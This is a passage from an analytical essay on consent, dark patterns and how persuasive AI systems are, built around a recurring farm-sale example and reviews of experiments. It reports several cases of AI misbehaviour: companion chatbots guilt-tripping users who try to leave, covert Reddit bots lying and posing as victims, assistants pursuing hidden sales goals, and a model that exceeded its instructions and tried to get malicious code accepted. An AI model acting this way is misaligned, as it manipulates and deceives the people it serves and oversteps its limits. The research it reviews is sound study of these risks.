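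Strudler thinks silence is sometimes unacceptable. Someone selling a house with a cracked foundation should disclose the crack, and the law treats failing to do so as fraud. A lawyer who sells property to his own client must reveal everything the client might reasonably find relevant. Whether silence is acceptable therefore depends on what the fact is and how the two parties are related.

The Disney case supports the buyer's silence about its £3m reservation price. The landowner does not know what the plot is worth to someone else, but he knows what it is worth to him, so he can refuse any price that is too low by his own standards. The embankment is different because it affects what the farm is worth to its owner. If she does not understand what the embankment does, she may accept a price she would otherwise reject.

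Edna's case is harder to distinguish, because the investors who trade with her are also mistaken about what they are buying. But Edna says nothing to them, and they formed their opinion of Toyota without her. The buyer in version 2 talks at length about the wet decades to raise the owner's estimate of the flood risk. Breakey quotes the philosopher B. J. Diggs, who held that a person who tries to persuade takes on more responsibility than one who only offers advice. Even if the buyer had a right to stay silent about the river, that would not include a right to give a one-sided account of it.

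The buyer might then say that the owner accepted the risk by dealing with it at all. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, uses a similar idea to defend even some lies. He compares negotiation to poker, where a player who announces that he does not consent to bluffing, and then sits down anyway, cannot complain when someone bluffs, because he has assumed the risk. On Strudler's account, a person assumes a risk only if he exposes himself to it knowingly and voluntarily, and it is fair to impose it on him. Strudler thinks experienced bargainers often assume the risk of lies about reservation prices, partly because such lies protect each side from the other and both sides can use them.

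The defence does not extend easily to version 2. Strudler makes an exception for naive negotiators who do not appreciate the risk, and he warns that lies about material aspects of a deal can make a fair bargain virtually impossible. The embankment is certainly material, though the buyer slanted the truth about it rather than lying. Nearly everyone who faces a superhuman persuader is naive in Strudler's sense. The owner may know that buyers are selective but have no idea how much a very skilled selection can change her estimate. She also could not use the same methods on the buyer, so the two sides do not share the risk fairly.

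### Who supplies the other side

Breakey excuses open advocates partly because their listeners can look elsewhere, but *Sophistry on steroids?* (McKenna 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this will always help. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and no one person can think of them all, so people depend on a "marketplace of arguments" that others supply. Like the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for a fee, AI systems can argue for any conclusion, and they can produce arguments in enormous numbers. McKenna worries that the few companies that can afford to build the leading systems could come to dominate the supply. McKenna does not assume that AI is far more persuasive than people, and does not think it irrational to accept a good argument that an AI system produced.

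McKenna is writing about public debate, but the same thing could affect a bargain. Suppose the owner distrusts the buyer and looks for other opinions about the river. She reads the local news, asks an AI assistant and talks to neighbours who have done the same. If the company behind the buyer produced most of what they all read, each source could be accurate and the sources together could still favour selling. If the buyer suppressed nothing in its own conversation with her, that conversation would pass Breakey's test, but she would be no better informed than if it had hidden the evidence itself.

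Requiring the buyer to be truthful would not solve this. The farmer would need sources that the buyer's company neither owns nor fills with material. For the flood risk, the river authority's records might be enough. It is much harder to say what a balanced set of arguments about whether to keep farming would contain. McKenna expects people to disagree about balance on many of the questions where companies and governments are likely to use persuasive AI.

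## How far dark patterns change what people agree to

A persuader can also influence what people agree to by designing how they give their agreement. Websites do this with dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term in 2010. Dark patterns are useful evidence about whether markets exploit people's weaknesses, because researchers can test them without a theory of what people really want. The researchers make the same offer to similar groups of people, with and without the dark pattern, and compare how many accept.

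### How the designs work

Some designs mislead people about the terms. A shop using hidden costs reveals a fee only at the last step or puts the monthly charge in small print. A trick question is worded confusingly, so that people who mean to refuse click the button to accept.

Obstruction makes refusing harder than accepting. A service may let a customer join with one click but make her go through several pages to leave. She may understand what is happening and still give up because leaving is not worth the trouble.

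A preselected option takes advantage of people's habit of leaving things as they are. If an airline ticks the box for travel insurance in advance, a passenger who doesn't notice it buys the insurance. It is doubtful that she consented to this, because consent is an act and she meant only to buy a ticket.

False urgency often uses a countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero. The timer is a lie, so if it produces the sale, it is wrong even on the force-or-fraud view. Shaming words the refusal as an embarrassing statement, such as a button labelled "No, I like paying full price". The button doesn't mislead anyone about the offer or hide anything, so of all these designs it is the closest to the flattery in version 3 of the farm sale.

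### Experiments with an unwanted subscription

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested how well dark patterns work on a representative sample of almost 2,000 American adults. Participants answered survey questions about privacy and then saw an offer of identity-theft protection, free for six months and billed monthly after that. They believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and told them so at the end.

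One group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the buttons were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who chose "Other options" had to confirm that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then give a reason. In the aggressive version, people who still declined also had to sit through screens of information about identity theft, each with a ten-second timer, and then answer a trick question.

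| Version | Share who accepted | Compared with the plain choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 2.3 times |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 3.7 times |

Suppose that the aggressive version put off nobody who would otherwise have accepted. The share of its acceptances that the design produced is then

1 − 11.3/41.9 ≈ 73%.

For the mild version it is 56%. This matters for consent because one condition for rejecting an agreement was that the person would not have agreed without the other party's interference. Most people who accepted under dark patterns met that condition, though nobody could tell which ones. It is less clear that they all made a mistake. Someone who accepted just to get past the screens may have known what she was doing, like the parent who buys a phone for a week of peace.

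Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the monthly charge, which was $2.99 or $8.99 in this experiment and $8.99 or $38.99 in a second one. When they used dark patterns, the higher price did not detectably change how many people accepted. An agreement is suspect if the other party's methods would have produced it just as easily on worse terms, and that seems to have happened here. The free period weakens the evidence somewhat, since people who planned to cancel before paying had little reason to care about the price.

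The second experiment, with about twice as many people, tested the designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction raised acceptance the most. Loaded language and claims that many others had signed up had a moderate effect. Messages urging people to act at once had no detectable effect. This suggests that the deadline in version 3 might matter less than the flattery and framing, although a deadline is easier to ignore on a cheap subscription than when £0.8m is at stake.

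Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark patterns than well-educated people were. The aggressive ones angered many participants, but the mild ones did not. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to choose mild designs, which affect less educated customers most.

Dark patterns can work even on people who are trying to resist them. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* discusses work by Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and colleagues on whether consumers can protect themselves. In a later experiment, the researchers built dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video-streaming site and told people to protect their privacy as much as possible. Obstruction, preselection and confusing wording still got many of them to give up private information. This is a problem for anyone who defends such agreements by arguing that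 an attentive adult could have refused.

### From subscriptions to large agreements

These experiments are much weaker evidence about a sale like the farm owner's. No participant expected to pay more than $38.99 a month, and a person selling a £1m farm would read more carefully and probably hire a solicitor. The participants also made a single choice within a few minutes while trying to complete a survey, and some may have accepted just to finish sooner. A real customer could also try to cancel when the first bill came.

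People also could not bargain. They could accept or refuse, but not ask a question or make a counter-offer. There is little experimental evidence on whether similar methods change large agreements that people negotiate over weeks.

The results may also understate what a skilled persuader could do. Everyone in a group saw the same screens, but a good salesman watches how a customer reacts and changes his approach. So 41.9% is not an upper limit, even for small purchases.

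### How common dark patterns are

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, used software to search 11,286 English-language shopping sites. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them, or about 11.1%, a figure that *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) repeats. The software looked for telltale text on the way to the checkout, so it would have missed visual tricks and obstacles to cancelling.

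Mathur and colleagues also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns. This fits a phishing equilibrium, in which any profitable chance to exploit a weakness is taken by some firm. A small shop can exploit its customers' weaknesses without having to discover them, for example by buying a countdown timer from a supplier.

In 2024, consumer authorities from 26 countries examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions and found at least one possible dark pattern on 75.7% of them, a far higher share than in the earlier survey. The difference does not show a trend, because the authorities looked only at subscription sellers, where obstruction is especially profitable, and used people instead of software to do the checking.

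Estimates of the total cost are rough. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the European consumer campaign group BEUC, puts the harm at at least €7.9bn a year. The European Commission expects its new proposals to save consumers up to €13.7bn a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Both figures cover many practices besides dark patterns. Even the larger one is only about €30 a year for each person in the European Union, which helps to explain why few victims complain.

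### Chatbots and companion apps

A chatbot can use similar tactics in conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that DarkBench, a set of tests for such behaviour, found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. DarkBench counts a wide range of behaviour, including agreeing too readily with the user and favouring the developer's products. It measures what chatbots write, not whether people act on it. The tests date from 2025, so the newest models may behave differently.

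The best evidence on how people respond comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps react when a user says goodbye. Many of the apps earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they gain if people stay. The researchers had a language model play the user, chat briefly with characters on six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic such as guilt or neediness, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, which shows that a companion app can operate without these tactics.

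De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received either a plain goodbye or one of the manipulative replies. They could end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

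| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
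| Saying it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

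Part of the hint's measured effect comes from the comparison. "Goodbye and take care" ends a conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" invites a reply, and an honest friend who had something to add would also have kept people talking. But the researchers gave this reply to everyone in the group, whether or not the chatbot had anything to add, so it was closer to a trick than to a friend's afterthought. Each person also lost only a minute or so.

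The results bear on Thornton's claim that reputation protects customers. Pretending to grab people made them want to leave the app, so a company that used this tactic might well lose business. The hint kept people longest without making them more likely to leave the app, although they rated it more manipulative than a plain farewell. Reputation would therefore do little to discourage the tactic that worked best. *AI Watchdog* cites similar findings that people who recognise a manipulative design still report being influenced by it.

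Shops' AI assistants could use such tactics on customers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines assistants that target customers' vulnerabilities to benefit the business. More than 10,000 websites already use third-party chatbot software, and developers train the models behind these chatbots to put the business's instructions above the customer's. A shop could therefore give its assistant a hidden sales target, which the assistant could pursue through advice that seems helpful.

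An assistant might also work out which tactics would work on each customer. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found signs that language models can predict how susceptible someone is to a bias using only earlier conversation and demographic clues. The results were mixed, and the paper recommends the models for predicting how groups behave, which is easier than predicting what one person will do. Customers would not necessarily be safer if they sent AI agents to shop for them. *AI Watchdog* notes that such agents have followed dark patterns too.

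### How the law separates dark patterns from persuasion

In the United States, according to the law student Sauntharya Manikandan, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates dark patterns mainly under a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This resembles the proposal that an agreement is invalid when the person could not reasonably be expected to resist. An advertisement that makes someone want a product is lawful under the FTC's test if she can easily decide not to buy it.

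The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Cancelling had involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The FTC also sued under a law requiring online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel. Shortly before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon then settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay a $1bn penalty and refund $1.5bn to an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, instead of one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

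Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that fall under the EU's consumer and data protection laws.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close this gap. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it would not require significant harm, so it could cover a business that takes a few pounds from each of a million people. The Commission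 could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on the proposal, and its rules would apply a year after it became law.

"Manipulate" is as hard to define in a statute as in philosophy, so the proposal adds a list of designs that are always illegal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, cites a count of ten, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. A court could apply the list without deciding whether a particular customer reasoned badly. The Commission could also add designs to the list without asking Parliament for a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover offline practices too.

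A list works best against designs that many companies repeat. An AI assistant that wrote a new appeal for each customer might never use a listed design, so a regulator would have to rely on the general ban and show that the conversation was likely to manipulate people. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal would protect consumers when AI agents are involved. The Commission's preferred option included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed article protects only minors and people whose sensitive data an advertiser uses. The new law probably wouldn't help the farm's owner anyway, because it protects consumers from traders, and she is selling her business.

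## How persuasive AI systems are, and what makes them so

Unlike a fixed screen, a persuader in a conversation can answer each person's objections. Researchers have tested AI systems at this against some of the most persuasive people they could recruit, and the AI systems were more persuasive, at least in short text conversations. Their advantage seems to come more from how many facts, or apparent facts, they can supply in a few minutes than from charm or cunning.

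### AI systems against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners whether the persuader was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

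The experts had good reason to try hard, since the best of them could win £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

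| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved listeners | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Of the listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The researchers estimate that none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments matched the AI average.

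The fourth experiment compared the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI model increased it by 21.3p. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that such small gifts reveal much about larger ones.

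### What happened when the AI had to slow down

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had changed people's minds, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

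The researchers then made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the persuaders moved listeners. That figure is a correlation between group averages, and the experiment limited length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

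Together, the cap on message length and the wait reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. If such a cap were used as a safeguard, an AI buyer would still persuade about as well as a coached champion debater.

### More facts, and more false ones

The same research group had already found signs that information was the key to persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, giving the models eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the plain instruction.

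Personalisation added only about 0.4 points, which is some evidence against the idea that AI persuaders will win mainly by finding each person's private weaknesses. But the models knew little more than the listener's stated opinion and nine facts such as age and party. A buyer that had found the letter from the owner's father would know something far more useful than any of these.

Later training made more difference than added computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, whereas the researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a buyer would not need the largest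 system to persuade well.

Most of the models' claims (81%) were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts raised its claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25 and lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Going from 10 claims to 25 at those rates would raise the number of true claims from about 8 to 15 and the number of false ones from about 2 to 10.

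The falsehoods were probably a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, listeners were about as likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up whether few or many of its claims were false, and false claims were correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones were.

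### Whether a flood of claims is rational persuasion

The AI systems gave relevant reasons, and about half of the people who had opposed a proposal still didn't support it afterwards. In those respects, the conversations look like rational persuasion.

The listeners may not have been able to weigh what they read. They saw 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take 74 minutes.

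Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, people are responding to reasons, even if some are false. In the third, they are relying on a rule that works reasonably well with humans, because a person who can produce 37 relevant facts has usually studied the subject. The rule fails with an AI system that could produce as many for the opposite conclusion. The farm's owner would face the same problem with a favourable survey if she did not know how many others the buyer had commissioned.

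The false claims are hard to classify. If nobody intended the listener to believe a particular falsehood, they are not deception in the usual sense. On Bromwich and Millum's account, a lie voids consent only if the liar has reason to believe that it hides a deciding fact. A system that cannot tell which of its claims are false has no such reason, but a company that knows three in ten of them are false does, because it can expect some of them to decide sales. Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence fits the false claims better, since the system adds claims because they persuade, whether or not they are true.

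The number of claims does not by itself seem enough to make persuasion irrational. A long scientific report contains far more than 37 claims, and its readers are still free to disagree. The listener needs the time and means to check the claims before she commits. The farm's owner could do this with a month and an adviser, but not if she had to sign at the end of a 14-minute chat. So a rule that limited the buyer's conversation but let it send unlimited records would protect her only if she had time to go through them, or someone to do it for her.

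She may also be less inclined to argue with an AI system than with a person. In studies reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had written them. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently thought an AI's opinion was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. In the contests with human experts, listeners did not know which persuaders were AI systems, so an AI that identified itself might do even better than those results suggest.

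### Google DeepMind's test of manipulative tactics

If AI systems persuade mainly by giving people information, manipulation may add little. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, in their terms, supplies facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up to the person's scrutiny. They measured separately how often the model tried to manipulate people and how often people changed their minds.

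Researchers ran nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A third of the people read slanted information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer a risky fund. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and in the other half gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, people could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or putting a bonus of about £1 into the investment they had chosen.

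An AI classifier checked the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model given manipulative instructions, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often, and both did better than the cards.

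The results for money and health were less consistent. With investments, the manipulative version more often strengthened existing preferences, but it did not reverse more of them or get more people to invest their bonus. With supplements, it did reverse more preferences. The version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences about supplements, perhaps because the model's safety training makes it cautious about health.

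Some tactics may have backfired. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups or sowing doubt about the person's surroundings was associated with more. These are only correlations. For example, a model may appeal to fear because the listener is already resisting.

So more manipulation did not reliably mean more success. This matters for the view that consent fails when a persuader gets around reason, because a regulator who removed every manipulative tactic might leave much of an AI system's power to persuade untouched. But the list of tactics did not include flattery, the main tactic in version 3 of the farm sale, and a model has little chance in a chat of a few turns to build the kind of relationship described in version 5. The results also varied by country, with India differing from the other two on most measures, so they may not hold elsewhere.

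### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again. After a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. People who had heard the appeals for Save the Children were offered a new bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

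In the earlier experiments, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after one month. At a steady rate, the effect would halve about every three weeks. If the effect of flattery faded that slowly, rather than halving every week as in the earlier example, a buyer that had to wait three weeks would at first need to lower the owner's price by only £0.4m instead of £1.6m. The effect of flattery may well fade faster than changes in political opinion, but a delay meant to protect the owner from mistaken beliefs might have to last months.

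Persuasion that fades can also have lasting effects if someone acts on it before it wears off. The people who gave to Save the Children did not get their money back when the appeal's effect faded, and the owner would not get her farm back either.

### Why so little of this appears outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no sign of AI influence in elections and markets, where it should be visible if AI systems persuade this well. Campaigns spent at least $187m on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text reported a reply rate of 1.7%. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached much of a real audience.

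Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have volunteered to listen, probably do not hold their views very strongly, and trust the chatbot by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful saving but not a revolutionary one.

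The reply rate alone could explain most of the silence. If the 1.7% of voters who replied had moved by 13 points, as people did in the experiments, the average voter on the campaign's list would have moved by

0.017 × 13 ≈ 0.2 points.

Nobody could find an effect that small in an election result. The midterms are therefore good evidence that AI systems struggle to get people to listen, but weak evidence of how well they persuade those who do. The advertisements are even weaker evidence of this, because they were not conversations, and the *Science* experiments found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages.

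Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI's real-world persuasiveness is somewhere between that of a median human and that of a median professional. Persuasion here includes building relationships and leading movements, as well as arguing. One reason Linch gives, in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), is that jobs built on persuasion have taken up AI no faster than other office work, whereas software engineers have taken it up very quickly. This is suggestive, but employers may have other reasons to keep human salespeople, such as customers who want to meet someone.

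One covert experiment points the other way. According to Linch, researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the accounts seem to have been more persuasive than about 98% of human users. Some lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had come to hear arguments, so the result fits the theory that attention is the main obstacle to persuasion.

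That obstacle hardly exists in a bargain. An owner considering a sale has to deal with the buyer, and she will read its messages carefully because so much depends on them. The other half of Tadepalli's explanation favours her, because she knows her own farm far better than most people know a policy proposal, and she expects a buyer to argue for a low price. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

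### How far this is from winning any answer

Current systems are far from able to persuade people to give any answer, since about half of their opponents in the 2026 experiments still did not change their minds.

The farm sale gives a rough sense of the scale. The owner thinks flooding is 25% likely and will sell for £0.8m only if she comes to think it at least 50% likely. If the buyer could raise her estimate by 13 points, as much as AI systems moved people's political views, she would put the risk at 38%, value the farm at about £0.9m and refuse. In the *Science* experiments, the researchers estimated that a system combining all the most effective methods would move people who initially disagreed by 26 points. That shift would take her to 51%, and she would sell. This is only an illustration, because agreeing with a policy is different from estimating a risk, but it suggests that a persuader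 could do serious damage in a bargain without being able to get whatever answer it wanted.

These experiments also don't test whether people's agreement still depends on the merits of the deal. To test this, researchers would have to offer similar people good and bad deals, have the same AI system argue for both, and compare how many people accepted each. Akbulut and colleagues came close by having the model argue for a steady fund to some people and a risky one to others, but their main results combine the two. The subscription experiments, in which a higher price made no detectable difference under dark patterns, are closer to this test. Listeners' failure to notice false claims is a bad sign, because a false claim is the easiest way to make a bad deal look good.

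There is almost no evidence about bargaining over large sums. Experiments on AI systems selling to shoppers come closer, but in the studies covered here nobody could lose more than a few pounds, and the persuader did not gain what the listener gave up. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the humans they tested, and that people may be harder or easier to persuade face to face. The UK's AI Security Institute, which funded their work, says in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that real cases do not yet show how effective AI influence is. It describes one case from its own testing, in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. Unlike the listeners in the experiments, the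 maintainer had not agreed to take part.

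## Whether standing by a choice afterwards shows it was free

Experiments measure how much AI persuasion changes people's minds, but not whether those people would object to how it happened. Under one proposal, the endorsement test, a choice was free if the person stands by it after learning what brought it about. Someone would show the farm's owner the transcripts and the buyer's notes on what was likely to sway her, then ask whether she still wanted the sale.

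The test is attractive mainly because the owner judges the buyer's methods herself, so nobody has to define manipulation and no official has to decide what her farm was worth to her. It also seems to give the right answers in the easier versions. She would have no objection to version 1, where the buyer showed her complete flood records. She would surely reject the sale in version 4 when she learned that the records were invented, and she might well reject it in version 3 after reading which compliments the buyer had planned.

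The disclosure must be limited to the buyer's methods. If the seller also learned that the buyer would have paid £3m, she would want to reopen the sale even in version 1, and few bargains would pass this test.

Later approval can also be a fresh decision. Suppose the owner in version 4 learns of the forgery and, at the same time, learns that the true chance of flooding is 60%, which makes £0.8m a good price. She may be happy to keep the money. But she would be making a new choice to accept the sale, like the one the law offers to victims of fraud, and this does not show that she agreed freely the first time.

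### Approving of one's own desires

The idea behind the test comes from Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. A drug addict may crave a drug and also want not to give in to the craving. Course notes from Pomona College quote a passage in which Frankfurt accepts that such an addict may say he takes the drug against his own will. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad to have it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that if his craving faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back.

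For Frankfurt, a person acts of her own free will when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Philosophers writing about autonomy adopted the idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics complained that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it means only admitting that the desire is one's own, addicts can identify with cravings they hate. If it means approving of the desire, the standard is too high, because people do not fully approve of many traits that are truly theirs.

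John Christman, who wrote that encyclopedia entry, included a person's history in his account of autonomy. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* quotes his early version, on which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. In his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, Christman requires something weaker than approval. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises it, a person is autonomous if sustained reflection, including on how she came to be as she is, would not leave her alienated from the way she lives.

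The endorsement test is closer to Christman's view than to that of Frankfurt, who did not think the origin of a desire mattered. Unlike Christman's view, the test applies to a single agreement and involves asking a real person, whose answer someone can record.

### Choosing a book with a persuasive assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came close to running the test on shoppers. In two experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored.

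One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and offered five books at a time. For some people, the assistant only listed the sponsored book first. For others, it was told to push that book hard. Another group got the same pushy assistant, but with "Sponsored" labels and a warning that it would promote some products. For the last group, the assistant was told to persuade people without their noticing.

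| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Average score for identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive assistant | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive assistant with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive assistant hiding its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

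People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. So talking to an assistant made little difference by itself, but instructing the assistant to persuade made a large difference. The five models did not differ significantly.

The labels and warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could have been chance. They did far less than the tags that Smith and colleagues tested, which named the tactic in each reply. People could see from a label that someone had paid to promote a book, but not that the assistant had written its descriptions to make the other four look dull. Some assistants presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

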